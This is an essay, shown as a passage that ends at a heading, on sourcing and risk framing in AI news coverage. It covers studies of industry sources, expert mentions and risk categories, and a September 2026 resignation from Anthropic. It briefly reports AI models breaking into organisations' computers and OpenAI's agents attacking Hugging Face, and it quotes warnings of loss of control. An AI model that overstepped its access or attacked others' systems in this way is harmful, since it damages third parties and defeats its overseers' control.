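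*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which researchers still cite, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. It counted each source once, however often they were quoted. Industry supplied 33% of these sources, compared with 17% from universities, and industry sources outnumbered government sources by six to one. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

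People often repeat the 33% figure with the wrong unit. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, which announced the study, gives it as the share of articles "based on industry sources". Brennen and Nielsen have both since described it as the share of unique sources, which is the safer reading. The two measures can differ. If ten articles each quote one executive and two professors, industry provides a third of the sources but appears in every article.

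On that reading, industry was the largest group of sources, but two thirds of the sources came from outside it. The word "dominated" better describes industry's share of the topics in the study, since nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, announcement or initiative, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. One article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

### Ten scholars and most of the mentions

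In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published a year later, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) asked which academics get into the news. They searched Google Scholar for people with a university email address who described themselves as specialists in AI or a related technique. They took the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for their names, going back to September 1980. They excluded Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954, and one other British scholar whose data were unreliable.

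| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars in the sample | 149 | 150 |
| Share of news mentions going to the ten most mentioned | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Share of academic citations going to those ten | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Scholars with a paid job at a company | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Scholars with no news mentions at all | 92 | 84 |

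These are shares of the mentions that went to 299 eminent academics, not of everyone who appears in news about AI, and a mention isn't always a quotation. The mentions were still highly concentrated, and more than half of these researchers had never appeared in connection with AI in the news outlets searched.

Women received few mentions in Britain, where ten of them together had 1.4% of the total. In the United States, eight women had 11.4%, more than expected for their number, although one or two famous people could account for this in so small a group.

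Brennen and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each of five factors was linked to a scholar's number of news mentions when the other four were equal. The factors were citations, years since first publication, sex, discipline and whether the scholar had a job at a company. The researchers chose negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are very unevenly spread, with many zeros and a few large numbers.

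A job in industry went with 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain and 20.6 times as many in the United States, the largest multiple among the five factors in both countries. Each extra year of research went with 7 or 8% more mentions. Citations had no statistically clear link with mentions in either country, so reporters were not simply calling the people whom other scientists rated most highly.

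The exact multiples are very uncertain. Given the study's standard errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 108 in Britain and from about 9 to 48 in the United States. Simple averages show a smaller gap, with scholars who had company jobs getting about 8 times as many mentions per person as the others in Britain and 11 times as many in the United States. The model's figures are higher because it compares people who are alike in the other four respects, but both methods show a strong link with industry.

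The cause of this link between industry jobs and press mentions is less clear. Brennen and colleagues note that companies hire famous researchers, so the fame may come before the job. The problem is worse because they recorded where people worked in 2019 but counted mentions from the previous 39 years. A professor whom reporters often quoted in 2005 and whom Google hired in 2015 would count as an industry scholar throughout. The sample also included Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, because Google Scholar listed an academic email address for him. On the other hand, they ignored ties to small start-ups, so some of the "independent" scholars had money in AI too.

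### Canada's most familiar names

In *Entraîner l'actualité*, the Canadian researchers Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues found a similar concentration in ordinary news stories. They used software to pick out names in 7,244 articles about AI that five Canadian publications ran between 2012 and 2021. Yoshua Bengio's name came up 491 times, in 344 articles, and Geoffrey Hinton's 190 times, in 117. The physicist Stephen Hawking was the most-mentioned critic, with 71 mentions, compared with 79 for the Terminator. Yves Gingras, a Montreal professor who specialises in the history of science and technology, had eight.

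Bengio's total of 344 is under 5% of the 7,244 articles. The same report cites an earlier study in which he appeared in 93% of the AI articles in *La Presse*, a Montreal newspaper. That study must have used a much narrower selection, because *La Presse* contributed about 2,200 articles to the larger collection, and 93% of those would far exceed 344. Bengio was far more prominent than any social scientist, but most Canadian articles about AI did not mention him.

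These names also show why a person's employer is a poor guide to their opinions. An English summary by Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, describes Bengio and Hinton as advocates of AI with a vested interest in its success. When the summary came out in April 2023, Bengio had just signed the pause letter, and eleven days later the *New York Times* reported that Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology. Reporters kept calling both men after their message changed.

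Dandurand and colleagues think this did little to help people who put present harms first. They argue that coverage of the pause letter overshadowed documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. A count of industry sources can't test that argument, because it puts executives who promise to cure cancer in the same category as executives who warn of extinction.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

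Companies appear to put forward few of the frames in press coverage of AI, according to the largest recent hand count. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker collected articles from one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The articles ran from November 2020 to November 2022, ending about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the study kept the 1,588 that contained some storyline about AI. Eleven trained coders marked each frame in an article and recorded who put it forward. Journalists accounted for 62.6% of the frames, economic actors for 13.4% and scientists for 11.5%.

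Journalists rank first because the study counts the speaker of each frame, and a reporter who writes in her own words that AI will help doctors counts as the speaker. The 2018 British study counted sources instead, so its 33% figure for industry is not comparable with the 13.4% here, and the difference does not show that industry's share fell by more than half.

Of every 1,000 frames, journalists supplied 626, economic actors 134 and scientists 115. Among the 374 frames that didn't come from journalists, economic actors supplied about 36%, only slightly more than scientists, who supplied about 31%. The share for economic actors is close to the 33% from 2018, but the share for scientists is much higher than the earlier 17% for academics.

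A ratio avoids the problem because it stays the same when journalists are excluded. Economic actors supplied about 1.2 frames for each one from a scientist, whereas in 2018 there were about 1.9 industry sources for each academic. The gap may have narrowed, or the difference between the ratios may reflect the different newspapers and countries. The categories also differ, since "economic actors" can come from any kind of business, and some of the "scientists" may have worked for AI companies, as many of the most quoted scholars did in 2019.

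Zai and colleagues then used a computer program to search the same articles for named people and organisations that were the grammatical subject of a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted these into groups. This method produced another ranking, shown in the table. The columns that exclude journalists are recalculated from the published shares.

| Group | Hand coding | Hand coding without journalists | Automated | Automated without journalists |
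|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | – | 14.6% | – |
| Economic actors | 13.4% | 36% | 18.6% | 22% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 31% | 20.8% | 24% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 9% | 32.8% | 38% |
| Everyone else | 9.3% | 25% | 13.2% | 15% |

Politicians go from almost last to first, and scientists move ahead of business. The program had trouble telling a speaker from someone the article only mentioned. In the sentence "The president visited a robot factory", the president is a named subject but has said nothing about AI. Titles such as "president" and "MP" also make politicians easy to spot, while reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles.

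Zai and colleagues report that a statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of shares. But the test value they print, 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001, so the disagreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Hand coding is the better way to identify who speaks, because a person reading the article can tell whether the president said anything.

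Because of the British study, Zai and colleagues had expected journalists to quote business people much more often than scientists and politicians. They concluded that their results did not support this.

### The *New York Times* and newer work

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports the highest share of industry sources, based on a single newspaper. In its sample of *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% included people from government, universities and charities. Among all the people mentioned, quoted or not, 61% worked in the industry and 3.5% worked for civil society organisations.

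This count covers people quoted, so it should be compared with Zai and colleagues' 36%, not their 13.4%. Industry's share in the *Times* was still nearly twice as high. ChatGPT could explain part of the difference, since by 2024 a few companies were in the news almost daily. But Barakat doesn't say how many articles were in the sample, and three months of one newspaper can easily be unusual. Barakat also works for The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, whose team invites journalists to talk about quoting a wider range of people. The result is a good reason to repeat the count elsewhere, but it doesn't show that industry normally makes up two thirds of the people the press quotes.

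More recent studies concentrate on generative AI. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, analysed the sources, subjects and attributions of responsibility in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Their main findings were that the two newspapers most often discussed effects on society and the economy, and that they placed responsibility for ethical problems on society more often than on individuals. Vicsek (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, drew 208 articles from those newspapers and the *Washington Post* to see whether the coverage was hype. None of these counts extends to September 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies were warning about the technology and reporters had to quote them.

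### Why reporters call the people they call

Two sets of interviews help explain the numbers. Brennen and colleagues spoke to 17 technology journalists in Britain for the 2019 study. The Canadian team, part of an international project called Shaping AI, interviewed 14 journalists; Blottière (2023) dates these interviews to the summer of 2021. Both groups are small, and people don't always know why they do things, but the two groups gave much the same answers.

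Editors need a timely reason to run a story, and companies constantly provide one by launching products, raising money and holding conferences. One British reporter estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the British journalists said they regularly wrote stories from press releases, though others strongly denied it. Many university press offices can't match the companies' efforts, and content moderators in Nairobi have no press office.

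The business pages strengthen the habit. In the two French-language newspapers that the Canadian team studied, a third of the articles on AI ran in business sections, although their report's summary says nearly 45%. *La Presse* once opened a separate technology section, but advertisers didn't follow and the paper closed it within months. A business reporter naturally asks who has raised money and who is running the company, and the founder is the obvious person to answer.

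Deadlines matter at least as much. A Canadian freelancer said that when an article is due the next day, you call someone who will talk that day, usually someone already in your contacts. The freelancer called this partly laziness and partly efficiency. A new contact takes time to cultivate and may say nothing usable. According to the Canadian report, the number of full-time journalists in the country has fallen from 13,500 to 10,500 since 2008, so those who remain have less time to look for new sources. A British journalist admitted that reporters, especially in broadcasting, find someone with "a plausible manner" and stick with them for too long.

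Some reporters take quotations from other outlets instead of contacting sources themselves. A writer for a British tabloid described rewording other outlets' stories, quotations included, as "bridging the line with stealing". If twenty websites reuse one quotation, a count of mentions includes all twenty, though only one reporter chose the speaker. Part of the concentration in the 2019 study probably comes from this copying.

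Many reporters also think that the people who build a technology understand it best. One journalist whom Dandurand and colleagues interviewed asked who could be better placed to discuss AI than the person building it. This belief is sensible for questions about how a neural network learns, but much less so for questions about whether a landlord should use one to choose tenants. The freelancer said that journalists call ethicists for articles on ethics, but never for articles about a new app. The freelancer added that even a journalist who is good at mathematics finds it hard to stay critical in front of someone like Bengio.

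A reporter looking for an independent academic may end up quoting a company employee. One British journalist complained that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". In Canada, Joëlle Pineau split her time between McGill University and Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-founded the start-up Element AI and later advised the American company that bought it. Readers can't take these company ties into account if an article mentions only the university post.

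Editors' ideas of what counts as news can also protect a company from awkward questions, when they treat its announcement as news but not its failure to deliver. Around 2016, a Quebec newspaper told three reporters to find factories that were really using AI. One of them recalled that they found almost nothing and realised that companies had been fooling them for two years. One firm said its system was ready to switch on any day, and then admitted that it wasn't. The reporter wrote the article but held it back, hoping the system would eventually work. The newspaper published it years later, with the failures in the last section.

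### Experts, outside experts and sceptics

Reporters also choose how to describe their sources. Barakat noticed that *Times* articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while one called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert", so only the professor's description was qualified. Another article reported that "civil society groups and academics warn" about lost jobs and disinformation. Because it didn't name them or say what they proposed, they had only part of what researchers call standing.

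Barakat found that the *Times* typically presented people from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they had argued. Such labels give a speaker's conclusion but not the reason for believing it. If a researcher tests a hospital's sepsis program and finds that it misses most cases, calling her a sceptic is accurate but doesn't tell readers that she tested it. People who warn about extinction object for the same reason when reporters call them "doomers".

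Journalists can also rank sources through what they write after quoting them. In a story about a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the *Times* quoted the centre's head, Imran Ahmed, on its right to do research. Barakat objects that the article then moved on to Elon Musk's other lawsuits instead of explaining how platforms were restricting researchers.

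Journalists sometimes also quote AI experts on subjects outside their expertise. In a 2020 interview with the *Montreal Gazette*, Bengio promoted a Covid-19 app that his institute had designed and explained how political leaders should persuade half the population to install it. Dandurand and colleagues point out that this advice had nothing to do with the technical work that made him famous.

Barakat's examples are well chosen, but Barakat didn't count how often the *Times* used each label or test how readers react to them. "Outside expert" may work as a compliment, since many readers will take it to mean that the person has no stake in the company. A newspaper could avoid the ambiguity by saying what the person does and who pays them.

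### The case for quoting companies

Reporters can reasonably defend quoting AI companies so often. Companies make much of the news about AI and hold most of the information about it. When OpenAI releases a model, it knows how it trained the model and what its internal tests found. Outsiders learned the details of how Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers largely because Anthropic published them. Fairness also requires reporters to ask a company for its side before printing an accusation, so even a hostile investigation adds to the industry's share of quotations. Brennen and colleagues say they don't blame the scientists who appear in the news.

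Barakat's two percentages allow a rough test of this defence. If people from companies appeared mainly because the stories were about them, they should make up a larger share of the people mentioned than of the people quoted. But in the *Times* they made up 61% of those mentioned and 67% of those quoted. The newspaper seems to have used industry people as commentators too, though the gap is small and could be due to chance.

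The defence of quoting developers is also stronger on some questions than on others. A company knows what it built, but it may not know what happens after the sale. The failures of Epic's sepsis program became apparent only in hospitals. Robert Williams could have told a reporter more about his arrest than the software's supplier could. Developers have evidence about the danger from future systems that nobody else has. That is a reason to quote them alongside an outsider who has examined the evidence, as METR's reviewers examined Anthropic's.

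Dandurand and colleagues recommend that newsrooms use a wider range of sources, and they planned a database of Canadian social scientists who study AI. A database is more practical than an appeal to reporters' consciences because it addresses the problem the freelancer described, which is finding someone who will answer the phone that day. But a sociologist from the database would still usually be commenting on something a company had just announced.

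## How the choice of sources changes what is reported about risk

Articles stress different things depending on their sources, according to Vicsek, Katalin Feher and Dennis Nguyen, so it matters that so many of the people quoted come from AI companies. The three researchers compared the sources in 208 articles with what each article stressed. The articles ran in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

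### Articles with and without an interested party

Three graduate students judged whether each article put more weight on AI's benefits or on its drawbacks, including technical failures and harm to people. They also noted whether the sources had a stake in the product discussed, usually because they were developing or selling it.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
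|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody invested in the product | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| All articles | 208 | 46% | 37% |

The remaining articles stressed neither. The third row includes some articles that quoted no one at all.

Vicsek and colleagues report no significance test, but a gap of 59 percentage points between groups of 52 and 41 articles is far too large to be chance. Differences between the newspapers can't explain all of it either. The *Journal* stressed benefits in 58% of its articles and the *Post* in 29%. Even if every article in the first row had come from the *Journal* and every article in the third from the *Post*, that difference alone would produce only a 29-point gap.

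Former employees, politicians and activists tended to appear in critical articles. Costs dominated in 56% of the 32 articles that cited former company employees (among them Timnit Gebru), 63% of the 35 that cited politicians or officials, and seven of the eight that cited activists. The newspapers cited activists in only eight of the 208 articles, too few for a reliable percentage, and people from companies in 155.

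None of this proves that changing the source changes the article. The subject influences both whom the reporter calls and how favorable the article is. A reporter writing about a product launch calls the company, and a reporter looking into a wrongful arrest calls the arrested man's lawyer. An article about the arrest would probably still have been critical if it had quoted only the software's manufacturer. To separate the effect of the source from that of the subject, researchers would have to give reporters the same story with different lists of contacts and compare what they wrote.

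Reporters can also challenge what their sources tell them. Of the 52 articles that quoted only invested people, 11 still gave the most weight to costs because the journalists added criticism of their own. They did so in 38% of such articles in the *Times* and 7% in the *Journal*. An editor can therefore ask for more scrutiny of a company's claims even when no outside expert is available.

Quoting a professor instead of a company's engineer may change little about how an article presents risk. Articles that cited researchers and engineers who did not work for companies still stressed benefits more often than costs, by 43% to 34%. Vicsek and colleagues explain that many of these people were describing systems they were building. A professor who has spent five years on a program that reads X-rays wants it to succeed, and may need favourable publicity to win the next grant. Studies that compare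 industry and university sources count that professor as independent.

It is more useful to ask what a source could gain from the thing under discussion. Campaigners can have a stake too, since a charity may raise money by warning about a danger, but Vicsek and colleagues looked only for stakes in AI products.

Articles that quoted only invested people were also almost four times as likely as those that quoted only others to suggest that things would improve. Of the five articles mainly about the future, four stressed benefits. Most of the bad news in these newspapers at that time was about the present.

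### Which dangers make the news

An article can stress AI's drawbacks without mentioning discrimination or extinction. The most common drawback in the three newspapers, mentioned in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. A quarter of the articles mentioned bias or inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy. Only five of the 208 raised mass unemployment. A few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and 9% mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks.

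*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a much larger count that includes the period after ChatGPT's release. It covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every negative effect of AI that an article described and sort the effects into categories. GPT-4o found at least one such effect in 16,312 articles. The table gives shares of those articles, and one article can count in several rows.

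| Kind of risk | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Hate speech, sexual images, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, water use |

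Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles that reported some harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of all the AI articles in the collection. Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles that reported harm, nearly twice as many. But existential risk appeared about four times as often as environmental damage, one of the main subjects of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. In those years, people who campaigned about AI's use of energy and water had more reason than campaigners against biased software to feel that existential risk was crowding out their concerns.

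The figures are rough. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the effects by hand and found that GPT-4o had identified 95% of the existential ones, but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged in other categories. The true share is therefore probably nearer 6%. GPT-4o's instructions also defined existential threats as unequal access to AI, evidently a copying mistake, and the model seems to have relied on the category's name instead. The ranking omits technical failures and some other categories because GPT-4o was poor at recognising them, so an article about a hospital program that misses sepsis might not count in any row. The collection also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

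Other rows include some catastrophic risks short of extinction. Content safety, for instance, includes instructions for biological weapons. Most of the content-safety effects in the hand-labelled sample concerned hateful, violent or sexual material, but even adding the entire row to the existential share would leave it below 16%.

### Differences between countries and political camps

Existential risk appeared in 9% of articles that reported harms in Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7% in North America, and was least common in Africa. Right-wing outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-wing ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) but mentioned environmental damage much less often. In Australia and New Zealand, 23.1% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, but the sample included very few such articles.

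*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looks more closely at six countries. It covers the same period and draws on the same news database, so it isn't an independent check on the first study. This time the researchers used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45% of harm-reporting articles from South Africa but only 25% of those from Israel. Deliberate misuse, such as fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks, was the most common category in Britain, India, Australia and Israel.

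In the United States, right-wing outlets reported on discrimination and toxic content more often than left-wing outlets did, in 36% of their articles compared with 25%. But the two groups often described different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed the American founders as people of color, and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color, and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. Both kinds of story count as "discrimination", so a rise in that category wouldn't necessarily mean more coverage of the people AI ethics researchers worry about.

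Similarly, the category for the safety and failures of AI systems, which accounts for about 19% of the articles across the six countries, combines extinction with ordinary malfunctions, so there is no separate figure for existential risk. In this category, American left-wing outlets wrote mainly about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose safeguards users could easily get around, while right-wing outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities and the loss of human control.

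Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with the research literature behind the MIT repository. Misuse, which 71% of the papers mention, ranks third among the seven categories in the papers and second in the news. Misinformation, which 46% mention, ranks last in the papers but fifth in the news. The researchers conclude that journalists focus more than academics do on tangible effects on society.

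The ranks offer some support for that, but the percentages aren't comparable. The papers in the repository are lists of risks, so each tends to mention most of the categories, whereas a news article may concern a single event. A risk also doesn't become larger because more papers list it. The comparison therefore can't show that journalists are neglecting the most serious dangers.

### Whether coverage changed after 2023

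Two other studies cover the years after ChatGPT's release but don't give a percentage for existential risk. One, by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, covers the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's account of the research, comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three.

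The other study, from the European Union's Joint Research Centre, is the largest and most recent. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used software to analyse 293,729 articles published by mainstream outlets around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. They mention extinction and an AI "apocalypse" only when describing a separate group of 4,813 articles from "unverified sources", outlets that fact-checkers and other experts consider likely to spread false information. But one of their examples comes from *The Nation*, a long-established American magazine, so the boundary between the two groups is debatable. They also did not count articles about existential risk, so their results don't show that mainstream outlets ignored extinction.

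Vicsek and colleagues believe that coverage of catastrophe grew after ChatGPT, but they have no figures for it. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles from the same three newspapers, names existential risk as one of five main fears, along with disinformation, lost jobs, bias and environmental costs. This suggests the risk had become more prominent than in 2021, when only a few articles mentioned it. Allaham and colleagues combined their articles from 2022 to 2024, so we can't tell from their 7.2% whether coverage changed from year to year.

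The amount of coverage did change. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues counted fewer than 1,000 mainstream articles a month on generative AI in 2022, and twelve times as many by June 2023. Even if existential risk had kept the same share of coverage, the number of articles about it would have grown about twelvefold. This may be why people remember many warnings of catastrophe in 2023, even though they were a small part of the news. By March 2025 the volume of coverage had fallen by nearly half. All these studies end before the company heads' warnings of September 2026.

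### Optimism and doom

Some critics say the press repeats the industry's optimism. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and journalism, says reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, adds that newsrooms rarely check later whether a product worked.

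The Joint Research Centre's count seems to support them. Positive articles outnumbered neutral and negative ones throughout the period, and fewer than 30% were negative. But software classified the tone, and a negative article isn't necessarily a warning about AI. Some negative headlines were about start-ups that had gone bankrupt or couldn't find investors. The researchers also searched mainly for terms related to generative AI and language models, so they would have missed most articles about face recognition.

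Vicsek and colleagues found less enthusiasm than the complaint implies. Most of the articles they studied made no grand promises, and those that did often limited them to a sentence or two linked to someone with a stake in the product. Disappointment was more common, as in a *Times* article that presented IBM's Watson, once a celebrated AI system, as a lesson in hype. Both the *Times* and the *Post* stressed drawbacks more often than benefits. The complaint is fair about articles that quote only a product's makers, and about much business coverage, but it doesn't fit all three newspapers.

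The opposite complaint, that the press promotes doom, has much weaker support. Existential risk appeared in fewer than one in ten of the articles that reported any harm. Counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a passing mention, so the figure may understate how much of the public's attention the subject received. The complaint may be fair about particular outlets or weeks, but it is wrong about AI news as a whole.

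Magalhães has a different objection, which applies to both cheerful and frightening coverage. He and Smit found that the three newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable but left open where it would lead. He thinks this served the interests of the big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. An alarming article can help a company if readers conclude that nobody can stop AI. Whether resistance deserves more space is a political judgement that can't be settled by counting articles.

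### When quoting both sides misleads

Quoting a wider range of sources can make reporting on risk less accurate, as coverage of climate change shows. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined a random sample of articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Over that period, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for the United Nations, stated with growing confidence that human activity was contributing to the warming. Yet 53% of the 340 relevant articles gave roughly equal attention to this view and to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was the approach closest to the scientific position.

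The reporters were following a professional rule that a fair article presents both sides of a dispute. The rule is also convenient, because a journalist who lacks the time or knowledge to check a claim can quote an opponent instead. The choice of opponent then matters a great deal. According to ScienceBlog, government officials overtook scientists as the most cited sources in 1989 and 1990. Those officials repeated sceptics' arguments and called for more research, which made scientists look evenly divided when they largely agreed. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder to address the crisis* (2022) reports that such coverage can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus.

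Boykoff and Boykoff also criticised balanced coverage of what governments should do about warming. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts their finding about the science but objects that they confused the science with policy. The objection is sound. Scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but how much people should pay to cut them, and how soon, also depends on what people value. An article that quotes several sides on that question isn't distorting anything.

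McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, analysed 4,856 articles on climate change published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate* reports that coverage became less biased over time, but that several conservative papers, including Britain's *Daily Mail*, remained significantly less accurate. Journalists can evidently change how they apply the balance rule.

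The comparison with climate coverage holds only for some questions about AI. Boykoff and Boykoff defined bias as a departure from scientific consensus, and researchers have reached no consensus on the chance that AI causes extinction, so quoting people who disagree about it is accurate. But nobody seriously disputes that face recognition led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams by mistake, or that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers. An article that gave a company's general assurances the same weight as either fact would repeat the mistake of the climate coverage.

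Two opposing quotations can also leave out most of a debate. In September 2026 a reporter could have balanced Sam Altman's warning about AI with Jensen Huang's view that the risks were overblown. But both men's companies profit from AI, and neither man would have been speaking for a patient or a content moderator.

Quoting only the two ends of a range of expert opinion also misleads readers. A reporter who quoted one researcher from each end of Katja Grace's survey would suggest that the profession was evenly split between the two extremes, when half of the respondents had put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or less.

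## A case from September 2026: one researcher's resignation and its coverage

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher little known outside the field, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". X had counted more than 150 million views of the post by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*. Most of the people who raised the alarm that week were current or former employees of the companies they criticised, so it is hard to say which side an "industry source" is on.

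### The posts and the interviews

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his whole thread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff sounded calmer in the press than in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to develop the technology first because they expected every rival to be less careful.

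He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made an agreement more likely. He added that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He did not mention discrimination, lost jobs or disinformation.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* also quotes his follow-up, which said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned.

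On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", but also said that nobody knew how to estimate the risk. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god."

International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collects several of Coxon's interviews. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models aren't clever enough to outsmart people. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. In *Wired* he said that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

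### Whom the first reports quoted

Seven articles from 9 and 10 September give some idea of whose words readers saw first. They are Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026); The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026); Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), written for the Associated Press; Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026); and three from Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Scoop* (2026).

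The seven articles illustrate the coverage but are not a random sample. All come from American outlets, and another seven might look different. The table counts only people quoted directly, even if the quotation is just two or three words long.

| Role | People quoted | Articles, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff of AI companies | Jacob Coxon, Geoffrey Hinton | 7 |
| Current staff | Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks | 4 |
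| Executives and company statements | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang, Anthropic | 3 |
| New member of OpenAI's board | Paul Christiano | 2 |
| Politicians | Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders | 2 |
| Academics with no past job at an AI company | None | 0 |
| Civil society | None | 0 |

Eight of the ten people had worked for a company that builds AI or makes chips for it, and the other two were politicians. Hinton is also an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, so a researcher who classified people by university post would count one academic. A longer version of the Associated Press report, in Fortune (2026), also quoted Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, who wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of AI's safety.

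In one of its articles, Axios reported that "critics say" the companies were exaggerating to raise their valuations and invite rules that would favour them, then replied that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened for months. Axios didn't name the critics, so readers couldn't tell who they were or what else they had said, and the critics had little standing in the debate.

Quoting AI company staff made sense in the first hours of the story, when the news was that they feared their own technology. The choice is harder to defend once an article also advises readers whether to believe them. Axios wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise" and that ignoring them seemed reckless, but an outside specialist could at least have begun to appraise them.

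Some articles also left out important qualifications that appeared in the same posts they quoted. Four of the seven quoted Hubinger's fear of extinction, but none quoted his statement that present models carry a low risk, although Axios said in its own words that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that most people could die if developers built a superintelligence without better methods of alignment and then lost control of it. Axios printed the condition, while Semafor quoted only "Most people could die".

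Outlets also disagreed on what to call Coxon. Gizmodo mocked him in the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Axios called him a whistleblower, which usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing, but in the same article he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that the race would make it do so. NDTV wrongly reported that he had spent three years at Anthropic; he had been there for four months.

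### What the critics objected to

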